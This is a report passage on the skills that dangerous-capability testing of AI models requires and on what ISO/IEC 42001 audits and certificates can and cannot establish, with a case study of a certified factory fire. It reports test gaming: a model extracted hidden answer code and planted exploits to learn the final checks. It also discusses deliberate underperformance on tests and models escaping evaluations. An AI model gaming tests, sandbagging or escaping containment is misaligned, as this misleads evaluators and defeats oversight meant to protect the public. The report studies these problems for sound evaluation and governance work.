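The evaluator next has to decide what counts as success. UK AISI recorded whether each model completed the 32-step attack and how far it got. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 but never finished. If the institute had scored only complete attacks, Opus 4.6 would have got zero, the same as a model that failed at the first step. Partial scores also make a small number of attempts more informative, because even a failed attempt is a warning if it reaches step 25.

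How evaluators combine repeated attempts can also change the result. Some count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in a fixed number of tries. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would have a 97% chance of passing if it got ten tries. Evaluators could accurately report either number. The 97% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying without consequences, and the 30% figure to one whose first failure would alert the victim.

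Software can't simply check a long written answer, such as a plan for a laboratory procedure, against a correct result. Evaluators often have another language model mark these answers against detailed criteria. The Network tells them to compare the model's marks with human marks on a representative sample, so the human markers still need to know the subject well enough to notice when a fluent answer would fail in practice.

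Scores are also hard to interpret without a human baseline. UK AISI's figure of 20 hours for its simulated attack is an estimate of how long people would need. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public under controlled conditions. Its baseline for each level of its games is the median number of moves among the people who completed that level. This leaves out anyone who got stuck, so the baseline is more demanding than a typical participant's performance.

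ARC Prize says that humans can solve all of its games, while OpenAI estimated from the records of human play that the average tester would score 48%. Both can be right, because a person can solve a game inefficiently and lose marks for the extra moves, and a game counts as solvable even if many testers gave up on it. An evaluator who wrote that a model had reached "human level" would therefore need to say which of these comparisons it meant.

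For many dangerous capabilities, the most useful comparison is between people with the model and people without it. If a novice can already find the same instructions with a search engine, the model adds less danger. To make this comparison, evaluators have to recruit human participants, assign them to groups and give them tasks that are realistic but safe. These skills are closer to those needed to run a clinical trial than to those needed for software engineering, and the Network's guidance does not cover them.

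### Checking whether the score is genuine

A model can score highly without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. The simplest cause is contamination, which happens when the questions or answers were in the model's training data. Keeping the test private helps. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they could not have seen beforehand, starting with models that process both images and text.

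Cheating is a more difficult problem. NIST uses the word for cases where a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, for example by disabling a failing software check.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated when METR tested it in June 2026. METR was trying to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a person would take) that the model can complete half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final checks would be. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

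METR then worked out the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three figures come from the same model and the same set of attempts. An evaluator that did not check for cheating would have counted the cheating attempts as successes and could have reported, in good faith, a time horizon of over 270 hours.

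The best method isn't obvious. Counting the attempts as failures makes sense because the model did not do the task as instructed, but it may understate what the model could have done honestly. Leaving them out is a compromise, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes seems wrong for a test of ordinary programming, but in a test of hacking, breaking into the scoring system might be good evidence of the skill being tested. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement.

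Detecting cheating takes patience and some suspicion. The Network tells evaluators to read transcripts of what the model did. When there are too many to read, it tells them to use another model to scan for suspicious behaviour and have people check a sample of the findings. METR says the wording of its own instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so evaluators may also need to examine their own prompts.

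Models might also deliberately underperform, which researchers often call sandbagging. This would be particularly serious in a dangerous capability evaluation because it would make the model look safe. A model might do this if it recognised that it was being tested and that a high score would lead to restrictions. The Network warns that models can behave differently when they notice signs of a test. A model may notice these signs without mentioning them, and researchers are still looking for ways to measure this unstated awareness.

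METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, but did not report that the model had underperformed on purpose. METR found the model's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to hide it. METR thinks nobody can rule this out with a traditional pre-release test, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

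When a model scores poorly, an evaluator should check for technical explanations before suspecting that it is hiding its abilities. The company hosting the model might be running a compressed version, or a formatting error might be garbling the instructions. The Network suggests comparing a few early results with published scores and investigating any large difference. Working out whether a low score comes from a weak model, a broken set-up or a model that is holding back is among the hardest parts of the job.

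### Drawing a conclusion no stronger than the data

UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access to the network. The simulation had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore said it could not be sure whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

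METR had to reach a conclusion without a usable measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR said it relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable response to a failed measurement, but it makes the conclusion depend partly on the developer's evidence.

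METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve its report. METR said the review had not changed any of its conclusions, but that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. An evaluator with less experience, or less confidence in its reputation, might have left out these disclosures.

News coverage doesn't always preserve careful wording. Reports compared Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the site's earlier coverage had made this mistake. An evaluator can reduce the risk by putting the test conditions next to the headline number.

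Other specialists also need enough information to check the work. The Network asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the version of the model, the company hosting it, the prompts and the scoring method. The Canadian institute in the Network argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold details such as test questions about biological weapons, because these could help someone do harm or end up in a future model's training data. Deciding what to withhold takes knowledge of the subject as well as of testing.

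### How these skills compare with ISO/IEC 42006

One person is unlikely to have all of these skills, so an evaluation team might combine a penetration tester, a biologist, a statistician and several software engineers, much as an audit team combines people with different backgrounds.

The table below compares the skills with the auditor competences in ISO/IEC 42006, using the clauses in the NABCB checklist. "Partly" means a clause requires related knowledge that would help an auditor understand the work, and "not at all" means no clause specifically mentions anything close to the skill. The standard fully covers none of the skills. This is not a criticism of it as a standard for auditors, and certifiers may ask for more than it requires.

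| Skill | Nearest clause | Does the clause cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a threat model | 7.1.3.4.1, risk management and impact assessment | Partly. The team must understand risk assessment in general, which need not include how attackers work. |
| Designing tasks with domain experts | 7.1.3.5.1, the client's business sector | Partly. Knowing the client's industry differs from knowing virology or hacking. |
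| Elicitation | None | Not at all |
| Building a secure, isolated test environment | 7.1.3.4.1, information security where applicable | Partly. The clause concerns security in general and does not mention containing a model. |
| Planning repeated runs | 7.1.3.6.1, data science methods | Partly. The clause does not mention sample sizes or uncertainty. |
| Scoring a model's answers | None | Not at all |
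| Establishing human baselines | None | Not at all |
| Checking for contamination | 7.1.3.4.1, data quality | Partly. Data quality is relevant, but the clause does not mention leaked test questions. |
| Detecting cheating | None | Not at all |
| Detecting deliberate underperformance | None | Not at all |
| Drawing a conclusion no stronger than the data | 7.1.3.1.1, principles of auditing | Partly. Auditors must reason from evidence, but about a management system. |

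## What can an ISO/IEC 42001 audit establish about dangerous capability testing?

An auditor who has never tested a model can still find out that a developer skipped a test, ran it on the wrong version of the model or raised the pass mark without approval. The audit's usefulness therefore depends on what ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to do about testing and how much of that the auditor checks, as well as on the gaps in the skills auditors are required to have.

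Two hypothetical clients serve as examples here. One is a frontier developer with 150 people in AI-related jobs that tests its own models before release. The other is an independent evaluator with 30 staff that tests other companies' models and wants its own certificate.

### The requirements that touch testing

India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 without changing it, so the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) gives the international text. Clauses 4 to 10 apply to every certified organisation. Not all of the 38 controls in Annex A are compulsory, and an organisation can add its own. The clauses and controls below are general, but all are relevant to dangerous capability testing.

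| Clause or control | What the organisation must do | What this could mean for a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.1 | Set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks | Decide how much help with a pathogen is too much |
| 6.1.2 | Assess risks in a way that gives consistent, valid and comparable results | Use test results to judge how likely a harm is |
| 6.1.4 | Assess the effects of intended use and foreseeable misuse | Consider what a criminal would do with the model |
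| 7.2 | Decide what competence people need, make sure they have it and keep evidence | Keep records on the people who design and run tests |
| 8.1 | Control relevant services from outside | Oversee any evaluator it hires |
| 9.1 | Choose measurement methods that ensure valid results | Explain why the test method works |
| 10.2 | Find the cause of a failure and look for similar ones | Trace a faulty test and check the others |
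| A.6.2.4 | Document verification and validation measures and the criteria for using them | Write down which tests to run and when |
| A.6.2.5 | Make sure a system meets appropriate requirements before deployment | Hold back a release until the tests are complete |

Control A.6.2.4 covers verification and validation. Verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. Helping someone grow a virus is neither part of a chatbot's specification nor an intended use, so the control covers a test for such a dangerous capability only if the developer has made the absence of that capability a system requirement. Clause 6.1.4 is a more reliable basis for capability testing because it requires the developer to consider foreseeable misuse, which is hardly possible for a frontier model without knowing what the model can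 do.

The most demanding requirement in the table is that results be "valid". Under clauses 6.1.2 and 9.1, an auditor can ask how the developer knows that its tests measure what they should. The developer must have an answer, but the auditor may struggle to judge whether it is sound or only well presented.

### A developer that tests its own models

The developer first decides what the certificate will cover. According to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certified "organisation" can be a single department. The developer could therefore submit only the team behind its business chatbot and leave out the researchers who test unreleased models. Two requirements make this harder. The certifier must include all significant processes and risks, and clause 9.2.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42006 requires the client's risk assessment to cover services that its AI management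 system relies on but does not fully contain. An auditor could ask how the chatbot team knows that the researchers' tests are sound, but the researchers' own work might still stay outside the audit.

This developer puts the whole company in scope, and its statement of applicability includes A.6.2.4.

In stage 1 of the audit, the team mostly collects and reads the documents that describe the management system, including the risk assessment and the AI policy, and then reports on whether the developer is ready for stage 2. Before stage 2 begins, the certifier reviews that report and rechecks the team's competence. If the documents show that the developer's most serious risk is biological, this is a natural point to bring in a biologist as a technical expert.

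In Stage 2, the auditors examine what the developer does in practice by interviewing staff, watching people work and checking records. According to NABCB's checklist, this is partly to confirm that the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures, and the general rules make the client's documented processes part of the audit criteria. If the developer's safety policy is part of its management system and requires a biological test before every major release, the auditor can check whether those tests took place. This may be the most useful thing the audit offers outsiders, who otherwise have to take the developer's word that it keeps its safety promises. But the developer can rewrite the policy, and the next audit will then use the new version.

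Suppose the developer wants to know whether its model can help a novice fix a failed laboratory procedure for growing a virus. The developer's biologists write 100 questions, and its policy requires extra safeguards before release if the model scores 50% or more. The model gets 46 right, the head of safety approves the result, and the developer releases the model.

| What the auditor would see | What would probably stay unexamined |
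|---|---|
| The written procedure for the test | Whether the prompts, tools and training brought out the model's best performance |
| The 50% threshold and who approved it | Whether the danger to the public really begins at 50% |
| A record that the 100 questions exist, or the questions themselves | Whether they cover the steps at which a real attacker would fail |
| A log with the model version, date and score | Whether the marking was right, or the model had seen the answers or held back |
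| The biologists' qualifications and training records | Whether another team would have got a higher score from the same model |
| The sign-off and the release date | Whether the person who signed understood how uncertain the score was |

The evidence in the left-hand column can reveal serious failures. The log might show that the biologists tested an earlier version than the one the company released. Someone might have raised the threshold from 40% without the approval that the policy requires, or the only virologist might have left in March without a replacement. An auditor who found any of these could record a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. The certifier must verify that a major nonconformity has been corrected before it grants the certificate, but for a minor one it only has to accept a plan to correct it.

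The score itself is harder to challenge. With 46 correct answers out of 100, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 56%, so the test doesn't show that the model is below the 50% threshold. Someone on the audit team may well notice this, since the team must collectively know about data science. But an auditor has to record a nonconformity against a specific requirement, and if the developer's procedure only compares the score with 50%, the developer has followed it. The auditor would have to argue that the procedure does not give valid results. A good technical expert could make that argument, but whether anyone does depends on who is on the audit team.

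Clause 9.2.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the AIMS is effective, ensure that the client has identified the controls its risk assessment shows to be necessary, and determine whether the client has achieved its AIMS objectives. The last requires auditors to consider results as well as documents, but their conclusion then depends on the test. If the developer's objective is to release no model above the threshold without extra safeguards, the auditor compares the score of 46% with the threshold of 50% and finds that the developer has achieved it. If stronger elicitation would have raised the score to 60%, the auditor and the developer are both wrong, because the test understated the model's capability.

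### What happens over the next three years

If the certifier grants the certificate on 1 March 2027, it must do a first surveillance audit by 1 March 2028 and another in the second year. To renew the certificate, it must complete a recertification audit before March 2030. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole system, but each must look at changes, complaints, the client's internal audits and whether day-to-day controls still work. The recertification audit covers the whole system and its performance over the three years.

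A frontier developer may release several models between two audit visits. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new risk assessment when significant changes occur, so the auditor should find one for each major model, but might not see it until customers have been using the model for months. The developer must promptly tell the certifier about major changes to its management system, but a more capable model that goes through the same procedure isn't obviously such a change. The certifier can make a short-notice visit in response to changes, though the rules don't require one when a new model is released.

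### An evaluator that wants its own certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that provide or use products or services that rely on AI systems, and a note to clause 4.1 lists "AI testers and evaluators" as a possible role. An evaluator that uses a language model to mark answers can therefore seek certification. But many of the Annex A controls are written for organisations that develop or operate their own AI systems, and an evaluator doesn't develop or operate the models it tests.

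The evaluator could leave control A.6.2.4 out of its statement of applicability because it develops no AI system, and a certifier might reasonably accept that. The evaluator could then be certified without being assessed against the control that most directly concerns testing, even though testing is its whole business. It could instead apply the control to its own tools, such as the model that marks answers, which would be worthwhile but would cover only a small part of an evaluation.

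A developer could learn more from the audit about how safely the evaluator works. The evaluator's risks include a model escaping from the test environment, a leak of dangerous test questions and the theft of an unreleased model. An auditor can ask who approves each network connection, who can open the biology questions and what happened after the last security incident.

The evaluator's own choices largely determine whether the audit establishes anything about the quality of its results. In ISO/IEC 42001, "performance" covers results achieved by using AI systems as well as the results of the management system, so an auditor could reasonably treat the evaluator's findings as something the evaluator needs to monitor. If the evaluator set an objective that a second team must be able to reproduce its scores, the auditor would have to check whether one had, whereas if the objective were to deliver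 reports on time, the auditor would check the delivery dates.

An audit can confirm that an evaluator followed its procedure without establishing that the procedure is sound. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can take over a simulated company network might have a procedure that requires only one attempt. If the model fails, and the evaluator records the failure and has a colleague review the log, the test conforms to the procedure. But one failed attempt is weak evidence that the model cannot do it. An auditor would find the records complete, and could question the method only if they understood the statistics.

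An evaluator could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it has tested many models, so the certificate isn't necessarily evidence of a track record. AIQI Consortium says that a newly formed organisation may be able to get certified before it is fully operational, provided it can show that its procedures and governance are in place.

### Material the client withholds

Before the audit, the certifier must ask the client whether any relevant information is too confidential or sensitive to show the auditors. The examples in clause 8.4.2 of ISO/IEC 42006 include source code, raw data and records about the design and effectiveness of controls. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that information. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit cannot take place until suitable access is arranged.

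A client therefore can't withhold whatever it likes and still expect a certificate. But in dangerous capability testing, the most sensitive material is often the best evidence. Test questions about growing a virus could help someone grow one, and so could a transcript of the model answering them correctly, so a developer has good reason to keep both from outsiders. Because the certifier's job is to audit a management system, it might reasonably decide that the procedure, the log and the sign-off are enough.

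An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't have to mention what the client withheld from the auditors. A reader can ask the certifier to confirm the certificate's scope and validity, but the audit report is confidential unless the client agrees to release it.

Evidence can also be difficult to share with an auditor because much of it belongs to the evaluator's clients. The evaluator may have promised a developer not to show anyone the unreleased model or the results. The certifier and the evaluator must agree on safeguards for sensitive information. For example, an auditor with the right background could read selected transcripts on the evaluator's premises, though the developer would probably have to consent as well.

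### How long the auditors have

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006, which is separate from the list of controls in ISO/IEC 42001, sets the minimum audit time. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives figures that the audit firm attributes to the standard. These figures depend on how many people work in AI-related roles and on what the organisation does with AI.

| People in AI-related roles | AI producer | Client with multiple roles |
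|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 auditor days | 6.5 auditor days |
| 26–45 | 8.5 auditor days | 11.5 auditor days |
| 126–175 | 13 auditor days | 17.5 auditor days |

Sensiba's table gives no figure for developers with more than 175 people. The imagined developer, with 150 people and more than one role, would get 17.5 auditor days, or 140 hours at eight hours a day. Divided equally among the 38 controls, that is less than four hours each, with nothing left for clauses 4 to 10 or for writing the report. A sensible team would spend longer on the biological test than on the wording of the AI policy, but even a day on that test would be generous, and it would not be enough to repeat a serious evaluation.

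It is also unclear whether a technical expert's time is added to this audit time or comes out of it. ISO/IEC 42006 gives its figures for the audit team and any technical experts on site, whereas the general standard does not count experts' time. If experts' time counts toward the total, two days with a biologist could leave the auditors with two fewer days.

Auditors save time by sampling. If the developer ran 40 tests in a year and the records of four contain an obvious fault, an auditor who picks three records at random has a 72% chance of missing all four. Picking ten records lowers that chance to 30%. A good auditor would start with the riskiest tests instead of choosing at random, which should improve the odds of finding faults in those tests. The audit report must include a disclaimer that the audit relied on a sample.

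### The case for trusting a good process

Despite these limits, a documented process makes mistakes traceable. An evaluator might discover that a harness setting has been lowering its scores, much as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3, and need to know which earlier results the setting affected. If it recorded the model version, prompts and harness for every run, it can find those results and repeat the tests. Without those records, it may have to withdraw all its results, or may be tempted to withdraw none. Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to look for similar failures, and an auditor can check whether it did.

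Testing skill also decays without upkeep. Someone who can spot cheating may leave, or a method that worked on last year's models may miss what new ones do. An organisation that regularly reviews its competence needs and audits itself is more likely to notice. This claim rests more on common sense about organisations than on measurement, but there is no obvious reason evaluators would be an exception.

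Some testing failures are process failures. When a misconfigured evaluation lets a model reach a real company, the cause may be that nobody was required to check the network settings before the run. An auditor who doesn't understand elicitation can still notice that no second person signed off on the settings.

A broader argument comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, who hold that tests of individual models cannot support every safety claim a company makes. Risk, they argue, comes from the interaction of a company's AI systems, its computing hardware and its governance. A test can be right about the model it examined and still give the wrong impression of the company. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen:

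- The evaluator tests the best-behaved model, while a riskier one is in use inside the company.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so the result no longer describes what customers use.
- Parts that are safe separately become dangerous together, for example when software links several harmless requests into an attack.
- The public product is secure, but a thief can steal the underlying model and run it without safeguards.

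In an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, an auditor can ask for a list of all the company's models, find out who approves changes after testing, and check whether anyone considered internal use. These questions need attention because Brundage and colleagues find that outside assessments of frontier AI concentrate on models and include comparatively little about how companies manage risk.

However, their argument supports auditing the company in addition to testing the model, not replacing the tests with a process audit. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", and even the lowest includes tests that an ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't require.

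| | ISO/IEC 42001 audit | Assurance Level 1 | Assurance Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 17.5 auditor days for about 150 people, by Sensiba's figures | Usually a few weeks to a few months | At least several months |
| Access to models | None required | Several versions, with the option to switch off some safeguards | Deeper access to several systems, with the option to remove all safeguards |
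| Auditor's own capability tests | None required | Private tests and limited red-teaming | Extensive red-teaming and a search for deliberate underperformance |
| Company's own tests | Examines procedures and a sample of records | Reviews the documents it receives | Repeats a sample of the tests |

Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could get some of this work, so they have an interest in audits that include testing. This interest isn't a reason to reject the argument, which also implies that their employers' model tests are not enough by themselves.

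The argument also applies much better to developers than to evaluators. A developer's safety depends on the whole company, so a company-wide audit is relevant evidence. When an evaluator reports that a model cannot take over a network, the reader mainly wants to know whether that one result is right. Good governance at the evaluator makes the result somewhat more believable, but it can't make up for a weak attempt to elicit the capability.

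### Why good records can hide a weak test

The organisation largely decides what counts as good enough, because it sets its own risk criteria, the competence its staff need and the criteria for its tests. Two developers could set their biological thresholds at 30% and 70% and both receive certificates. The certifier must make sure that the client's risk assessment adequately reflects its activities, and it could refuse an absurd threshold. But ISO/IEC 42001 contains no threshold, so the certifier would have little basis for rejecting one between 30% and 70%.

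The audit also doesn't require anyone to repeat the test. The general rules let an auditor observe activities and allow other methods, so an auditor could watch a test run or ask to see one again. Watching might reveal that staff ignore the procedure, but it would be less likely to reveal that better prompts would have doubled the score, because the auditor would see only what the staff tried.

Auditors can readily catch mistakes in tasks that a procedure can specify exactly, such as recording the model version or keeping the test questions private. They are less able to catch inadequate elicitation, the search for a model's best performance, because that search has no obvious end. A procedure that requires "reasonable efforts" could be met by an afternoon's work or three months' work. Even a procedure that sets a fixed number of prompts and a minimum budget cannot guarantee that the evaluator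 found the prompt that works. Dangerous capability testing depends heavily on elicitation, so it suits process auditing less well than, say, the control of training data does.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 50 out of 100 evaluators are good at elicitation. Organisations that are careful about elicitation tend to be careful about other things too, so 45 of the good evaluators pass the audit. But the audit doesn't examine elicitation directly, so 40 of the 50 poor ones also pass. About 53% of certified evaluators (45 of 85) would then be good at elicitation, compared with 50% of all evaluators.

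| | Pass the audit | Fail the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Good at elicitation | 45 | 5 |
| Poor at elicitation | 40 | 10 |

In a hypothetical group of 100 evaluators, 50% are good at elicitation. Among the 85 that pass the audit, 53% are good at it, compared with 33% of the 15 that fail. A certifier that brought in testing experts would do better, but as long as most poor evaluators can pass, failing the audit is a more useful signal than passing it. For example, saying which version of a model was tested is such a basic requirement that an evaluator that can't do so deserves suspicion.

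### Using the certificate to certify a product

The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 (*Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*, 2025) also lets product certifiers use the certificate "to avoid double tests".

The phrase is misleading if "test" has its usual meaning in AI safety, because an AIMS audit does not have to test any model, so there may be no earlier test to duplicate. The product certifier can, however, avoid repeating the audit's examination of management processes.

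A scheme for certifying AI models might require that the developer control changes to the model after release, and that the model be unable to take over a simulated company network. A current AIMS certificate whose scope includes the model could reasonably save the product certifier much of the work on the first requirement. It would not help with the second, because the AIMS auditor was not required to find out what the model could do on the network.

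An AIMS certificate does not justify accepting a developer's own test results. A developer could follow the testing procedure in its certified AIMS and still wrongly conclude that a model cannot complete an attack, because the procedure allowed too few attempts or used a weak harness. The same is true of an outside evaluator with its own AIMS certificate.

The passage is in the introduction, outside the numbered requirements, and says only that product certifiers "can" use the certificate. Whoever writes a product scheme decides what evidence it accepts. A scheme for frontier models could accept the AIMS certificate for its management requirements and still require a separate capability test from a body that has shown it can do one.

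## Do management-system certificates create false assurance?

A certificate gives false assurance when it makes readers more confident than the audit justifies. The worry combines two claims: that certified organisations perform no better than others, and that readers take a certificate as evidence about things the auditor never examined. Either could be true without the other. A certificate that perfectly identified the best-managed evaluators would still mislead anyone who took it as evidence that their test results were reliable, while an uninformative certificate would do little harm if everybody ignored it.

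ISO/IEC 42001 dates only from December 2023, so the evidence on performance here comes from older standards.

### Whether certified organisations perform better

Some of that evidence is encouraging. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California to compare those that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. The adopters were afterwards far less likely to go out of business. Among the companies that survived, sales, employment, payroll and average earnings also grew faster at the adopters.

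These results are evidence that management certificates are more than paperwork, but there may be another explanation. Ambitious owners may both seek certificates and expand their companies. Matching can remove differences that researchers can measure, but ambition is hard to measure. Even then, a certificate would be of some use to a buyer. If well-run companies get certified more often, a certificate is a sign of a well-run company, whether or not getting it changed anything.

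The results on injuries are more relevant to AI testing. ISO 9001 is about quality, so any effect on workplace safety would be a side effect of better management. Levine and Toffel found that injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO/IEC 42001 is about managing AI, so any improvement in an evaluator's technical skill would also be a side effect. If that effect were about as large, certified evaluators would make slightly fewer mistakes, but perhaps no fewer serious ones. This is a guess from one study of a different standard, but it is a reason to expect some benefit, though not a big one.

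The evidence on ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, is less favourable. Research on individual facilities found no significant difference overall between the environmental performance of certified and uncertified sites. Only the certified facilities that put the standard into practice well did better than uncertified ones. A firm may want a certificate mainly to look legitimate, and then do the minimum in its daily work.

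Good and bad implementers hold the same certificate, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between them. Suppose half of all certified factories pollute 20% less than similar uncertified ones, and the other half pollute as much as the uncertified ones. Certified factories would then pollute 10% less on average, which a small study could easily miss. A buyer who picked a certified factory at random would have a 50% chance of getting no improvement.

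Boiral (2007) studied nine organisations with ISO 14001 certificates and found a gap between what managers said about the standard and what the organisations did. The organisations also interpreted the standard differently, depending on their aims and constraints. Nine case studies can't show how common this is, but they are a reason not to assume that two holders of the same certificate work in the same way.

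An evaluator could drift in the same direction. Its procedure might require staff to read transcripts for signs of cheating, but the team might skip this whenever a developer wanted results before a release date. An auditor who sampled a few records from quieter months would find that staff had followed the procedure. To learn whether certified evaluators are better at testing, researchers would have to know how often each evaluator's results are right, which is much harder to find out than a company's sales or injury claims.

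### The Ali Enterprises fire

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012), in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*, reported that the certificate meant the factory had met international standards in nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages.

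*Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, by Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group that campaigned for compensation, cites a federal report that found the factory had no fire alarms and that the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs, and grids on the windows stopped people from climbing out. Survivors said managers had made them lie to auditors about their working conditions by threatening to fire them.

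Social Accountability International, an American non-profit, had created SA8000, and a related body accredited the certifiers. One of them, the Italian company RINA, issued the factory's certificate. Clean Clothes Campaign reports that RINA never visited the factory. RINA subcontracted the audit to RI&CA, a firm with no accreditation of its own and an unusually high approval rate in Pakistan.

RINA (2018) defended the audit, saying that the factory complied with SA8000 at the time, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards showed substantially different conditions. A manager can lock a door after an auditor leaves, but missing fire alarms and an illegal mezzanine are harder, though not impossible, to explain this way. RINA also said it could not release the audit report for legal reasons, so outsiders can't check which account is right.

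Either the auditors overlooked the hazards and the certificate was wrong from the start, or RINA is right and it became wrong within about two months, with no way for the people relying on it to know.

A court later found that the fire was arson. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* reports that the court sentenced two men to death and the factory's four gatekeepers to life in prison, while the owners received no sentence. No auditor could have been expected to predict arson, but a health and safety audit should cover whether workers can get out of a burning building.

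People also used the certificate in ways that went well beyond the audit. A news article archived by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news stories, reports that the owners' lawyer offered it in their defence, despite survivors' accounts of locked exits. Clean Clothes Campaign argues that it left the owners and their main customer, the German retailer KiK, with no incentive to make the factory safer. That is a campaigner's inference about motive, and "no incentive" is probably too strong. But a buyer who trusts a certificate may stop asking questions that would have uncovered the danger.

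How much of this could happen with an AI certificate? The table compares the factory with an imagined evaluator whose certifier follows ISO/IEC 42006.

| | SA8000 at Ali Enterprises | ISO/IEC 42001 at an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the audit | A management system and actual working conditions | A management system |
| Who did the audit | A subcontractor without accreditation | The certifier's own team, since it may not outsource the audit |
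| What it takes to see the danger | Trying the doors and looking for alarms | Knowing how to test a model |
| Access to the audit report | RINA refused to release it | Confidential unless the client agrees |
| Time for conditions to change | About two months between audit and fire | Up to a year between audits |

The ban on outsourcing is an improvement. Social Accountability International's board imposed a similar ban for Pakistan after the fire. RINA says the accreditation body also significantly revised the standard, especially on fire safety.

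The biggest difference from the Ali Enterprises case is that an AIMS auditor can do everything the standard requires and still leave readers with false confidence, because nobody asked the auditor to find out what the model could do. This makes the AI case more worrying. If the exits at Ali Enterprises were locked during the audit, the auditors failed at their own job. Better auditors would therefore help less here than they would have in Karachi, unless someone also widened the task.

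The fire is only one case, and it is famous because so many people died. It shows that a recently certified factory can still have lethal conditions, but we can't infer from it how often this happens or whether certified factories in Pakistan were safer on average than uncertified ones.

### Which certificates AI companies hold

Schellman issued Anthropic's certificate, which is one of the few held by frontier developers where the issuer is easy to identify. Cloud companies also got certified early. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 that covers Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract, Amazon Transcribe and Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models. A year later, AWS announced that its first surveillance audit had ended with no findings.

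This announcement is fairly informative, since a reader can see which services the audit covered and when the auditors returned. However, "no findings" means only that the auditors recorded no failures to meet ISO/IEC 42001 in what they examined.

Even basic facts about these certificates can get muddled. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an online reference guide, credits ISO/IEC 42006 with making certification credible in the second half of 2025, then lists Anthropic's January 2025 certificate as the first. AWS had announced its own two months earlier. More importantly, a reader could wrongly conclude that Anthropic's auditors had worked under ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO had not yet published at the time.

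The usual source for a worldwide count of certificates is an annual survey, Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* being the edition that covers valid accredited certificates and their sites as of 31 December 2025. The survey measures how far accredited certification has spread. It does not measure the quality of the audits, and it omits certificates from unaccredited certifiers. BSI warned in November 2025 of a possible "wild west" of unchecked or unaccredited AI auditors, though it competes with those auditors and so has an interest in the warning.

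### Whether the incidents of 2026 discredit the certificates

The 2026 incidents, in which models escaped from evaluations, are hard to use as a test of certification. In the most obvious case, OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face, but it isn't clear that OpenAI held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the time. The certificate Anthropic announced in January 2025 would still have been within its normal three-year term in 2026, provided that Anthropic passed its surveillance audits.

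Even an undisputed certificate doesn't mean that a developer will have no incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 includes rules for dealing with failures because some are expected. A certified developer can have an incident without breaking the standard, just as a hospital with good hygiene procedures will still have some infections.

The amount of testing also matters. Imagine that a certified developer runs 1,000 hacking evaluations in a year and models escape from two of them, while an uncertified developer runs 50 and has no escapes. Even if the uncertified developer's true escape rate were the same 0.2%, it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no escapes in 50 evaluations, so its record is weak evidence that it is safer. For the same reason, a certified company should not present a year without escapes as proof that its management system works.

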